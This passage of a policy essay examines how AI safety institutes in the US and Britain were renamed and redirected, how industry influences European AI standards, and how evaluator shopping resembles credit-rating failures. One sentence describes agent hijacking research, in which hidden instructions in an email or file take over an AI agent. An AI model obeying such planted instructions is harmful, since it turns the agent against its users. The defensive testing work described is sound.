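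Lutnick presented the change as taking politics out of the institute. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The two announcements differ in what they asked of the institute:

| | November 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Standards for safety, security and testing, and for authenticating AI-generated content | Guidelines on security, and help for industry in developing voluntary standards |
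| Testing | Emerging risks and known impacts | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical ones |
| Rival countries' models | Not mentioned | Compare them with American models; look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" |
| Work abroad | Coordinate with allied institutes, including Britain's | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensure US dominance of AI standards |

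The second renaming, to CAISSI in 2026, changed much less. NIST lists the same six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The name follows an order from Trump that the government call AI "super intelligence". By the end of September, NIST had also retitled its introduction to its AI work *Super intelligence* (2017). Dinner (2026) reports in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* that top NASA officials pushed to speed up the switch to the new term, which worried some employees. Terrill (2026) notes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. Politics clearly decided the wording, but there is little sign that the new term altered any test.

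The centre's technical work has also been fairly continuous. In January 2025, while it was still the Safety Institute, it published experiments on agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or file take over an AI agent. By March 2026 it had built a system that searches for such attacks automatically, according to slides from NIST (2026). NIST's November draft on uplift continues this interest in dangerous uses. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, MacKenzie described the 2025 change as the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

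The bigger change is in what the centre tests for. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and the centre published such findings about DeepSeek. These may well be useful to a company choosing a model. But even accurate findings could give a lopsided picture if nobody in Washington examines how American models answer questions that are awkward for the White House. The centre has also lost influence to the security agencies. Trump's June 2026 order gave the classified cyber benchmarks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

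Some of the centre's work serves both political leaders and companies. In March 2026 it was planning guidelines to help developers prevent distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. That would protect American companies' investment as well as the country's lead over China. The centre also needs companies' goodwill, because it has privileged access to leading developers' models through agreements with them, and access to private benchmarks through other agreements. NIST's AI consortium, which has more than 290 member organisations, will focus on innovation and adoption, although NIST has given the consortium's six task groups work on measurement and evaluation. A government institute can therefore come to favour industry's interests even if it takes no money from industry.

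An institute's budget limits how many of its listed tasks it can cover. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, while the British government had started its own effort with £100 million. On the American budget, a new priority such as Chinese models is likely to displace other work. Staff are also scarce, and in the March slides NIST asked its advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

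### From "Safety" to "Security" in Britain

The British government renamed its institute in February 2025. It said AISI would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

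Kyle's statement describes the software more accurately than the choice of risks. AISI released Inspect before the institute was renamed and kept developing it afterwards. Inspect runs whatever questions the user supplies, so the clinic company can still use it to check whether the assistant treats patients with foreign names worse than others, but the company cannot expect much advice from AISI on writing that test. General-purpose software is harder to distort than guidance because its users decide what to measure.

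### The edit to NIST's risk framework

The Action Plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. More than 16 months later, in early December 2026, NIST had apparently not done so, and the 2023 text was still online. The March slides list the revision among future work "to advance Administration priorities".

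How much the edit matters depends on how broadly NIST interprets the instruction. Under one of the framework's 19 categories, organisations should give priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks. NIST would presumably have to cut or rewrite that category. A literal edit would keep the advice to evaluate fairness and bias, because bias is not one of the three topics, but a broader edit might remove it. If the hospital's contract required suppliers to follow the latest version, the hospital would then lose the fairness check without agreeing to the change.

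People who think workforce diversity never belonged in a technical document could reasonably call the edit a correction. But if they are right, one administration's politics shaped the framework and another's are now reshaping it, as critics of government control expect. NIST also consulted on drafts and published the comments before it settled the 2023 text, whereas this time the White House had decided part of the result before NIST started drafting.

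### Who writes the European standards

No single government can order such an edit to a European standard, but Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, thinks companies have too much influence over these standards. In early 2025 it counted 143 members of JTC 21, the European AI committee, and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. That July it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and meeting minutes, and to improve the balance of interests.

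The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, explains why membership matters. The standards have to settle broad choices about how companies should design and use high-risk AI, as well as technical questions. For example, how often an assistant may miss an urgent case is partly a judgement about what patients should have to accept.

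In its reply, the European Commission cited a survey of JTC 21's working groups, begun in March 2025, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts could both be right if they classify consultants differently. Suppose a committee has 40 company employees, 15 consultants, and 45 people from universities, public authorities and campaign groups. Industry's share is 55% if the consultants count as industry and 40% if they count as independents. Settling the matter would require knowing who pays the consultants, but the committee's online platform records only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the Commission holds no official statistics.

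Head counts are a poor guide to influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group that writes the standards on risk management and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. But participants need money for years of meetings, which is easier for a large company to find than for a charity. The EU gives these two organisations, and two others that represent consumers and environmental groups, a total of about €4.2 million a year for their work on all standards, not just those on AI.

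In a reply that the Commission attached to its own, CEN and CENELEC pointed to their confidentiality rules and the public enquiry. They added that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, which the trade union confederation coordinates. Their code of conduct stops participants from revealing who made an informal remark, unless that person agrees. One benefit is that an engineer may be more willing to admit that an employer's product would fail a proposed test.

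The Commission defended keeping the minutes confidential by arguing that the 2024 judgment on free access does not apply to drafts, which are not part of EU law until the Commission cites the finished standard. The Court has not ruled on such documents, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026. The Commission also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but a weak reason not to disclose them. The Commission suggested that disclosure might affect the standards bodies' business model, but people buy standards for the requirements rather than the attendance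 list.

The European Ombudsman's summary of the outcome, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), records that the Commission gives the standards a meaningful review and is working to involve civil society. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November 2026, reports a request that the Commission press the standards bodies to be more open. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that set their own rules.

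### The comparison with credit ratings

Industry influence is more direct when developers pay the people who test their models. Nguyen and colleagues bring up credit-rating agencies for this reason. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into bonds could take their business to another agency if they expected a better rating there. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

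Letting developers choose among evaluators can distort the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 20% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. If a developer can try all three and publish only the best result, its chance of a mistaken pass rises from 20% with one evaluator to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

AI evaluators are in some ways more vulnerable to pressure from their customers than the credit rating agencies were. There are only a few frontier developers, so losing one customer could ruin an evaluator. Rating agencies are eventually embarrassed when bonds they praised default, but an evaluator's mistake could go unnoticed for years because a model may have a dangerous ability long before anyone uses it.

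The comparison is weaker on legal force. Financial regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so banks wanted high ratings whether or not they believed them. Developers do not yet need a private evaluator's approval to sell a model. If passing an evaluation became compulsory, as it would in the later stage of Hassabis's plan, developers would have a similar reason to look for the easiest test.

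A public majority like the one on FINRA's board would be a fragile safeguard for an AI standards body if it were narrow. With eleven public governors and ten from industry, one public governor who hopes for a job at a member firm could change the result of a vote. The risk would be especially high in AI, because many of the outsiders who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or may want to.

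### Remedies

Putting more government experts on standards committees would dilute companies' influence. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) recommends that the institutes take part because they have technical staff and do not depend on income from selling standards. That case has been harder to make since two of the institutes dropped "safety" from their names. The paper also describes what can go wrong when governments dominate. Critics say the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has weak procedures that let through politically motivated proposals, and some major American companies have left its standards work.

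**Independence by statute** would help protect an institute from ministers. Congress ordered NIST's risk framework in a 2020 law, but that did not stop the White House from ordering changes to the text. A stronger law could specify the institute's tasks, give its director a fixed term and forbid ministers to alter technical content. Neither the American nor the British institute had such protection when its government renamed it. Independence would offer much less protection from companies, which could still offer staff better-paid jobs, and it would make an agency that had drifted towards industry harder to correct.

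Publishing replies to public comments works against pressure from both government and industry. If NIST had to answer objections to a deletion in public, it would have to give a technical reason or show that it had none. JTC 21 could likewise explain why it rejected a proposal from a patients' group. NIST received about 400 submissions on the security of AI agents, and at an hour each, one person could read and answer them in ten weeks. Replies do not change who has time to comment, though. A large developer can assign staff to all consultations, while the clinic company may never hear about them.

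Much of this material is already openly licensed. If a future government removed something useful from Inspect, METR could carry on with the earlier version. The hospital can keep the 2023 risk framework in its contracts after NIST replaces it, as long as the contracts name that version. Doing the same with an ISO standard would legally require the copyright owner's consent. But a copy has no official standing, and the Texas safe harbour follows the newest version of NIST's generative AI profile, whatever NIST has removed from it. An open licence also doesn't provide a government's access to unreleased models.

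Mixed funding helps only if the funders want different things. Five developers that each pay a fifth of an evaluator's costs may all prefer an easy test. Combining public money, foundation grants and a compulsory levy on developers would leave each funder with less power to threaten the evaluator. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer would help even more. After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to complex bonds, but the final law ordered a study first and the Securities and Exchange Commission did not set up the board. In the example with three evaluators, such a board would bring the chance of a mistaken pass back down from 49% to 20%. It could draw the evaluator at random from an accredited list, so that neither ministers nor developers could steer a model towards a friendly evaluator.
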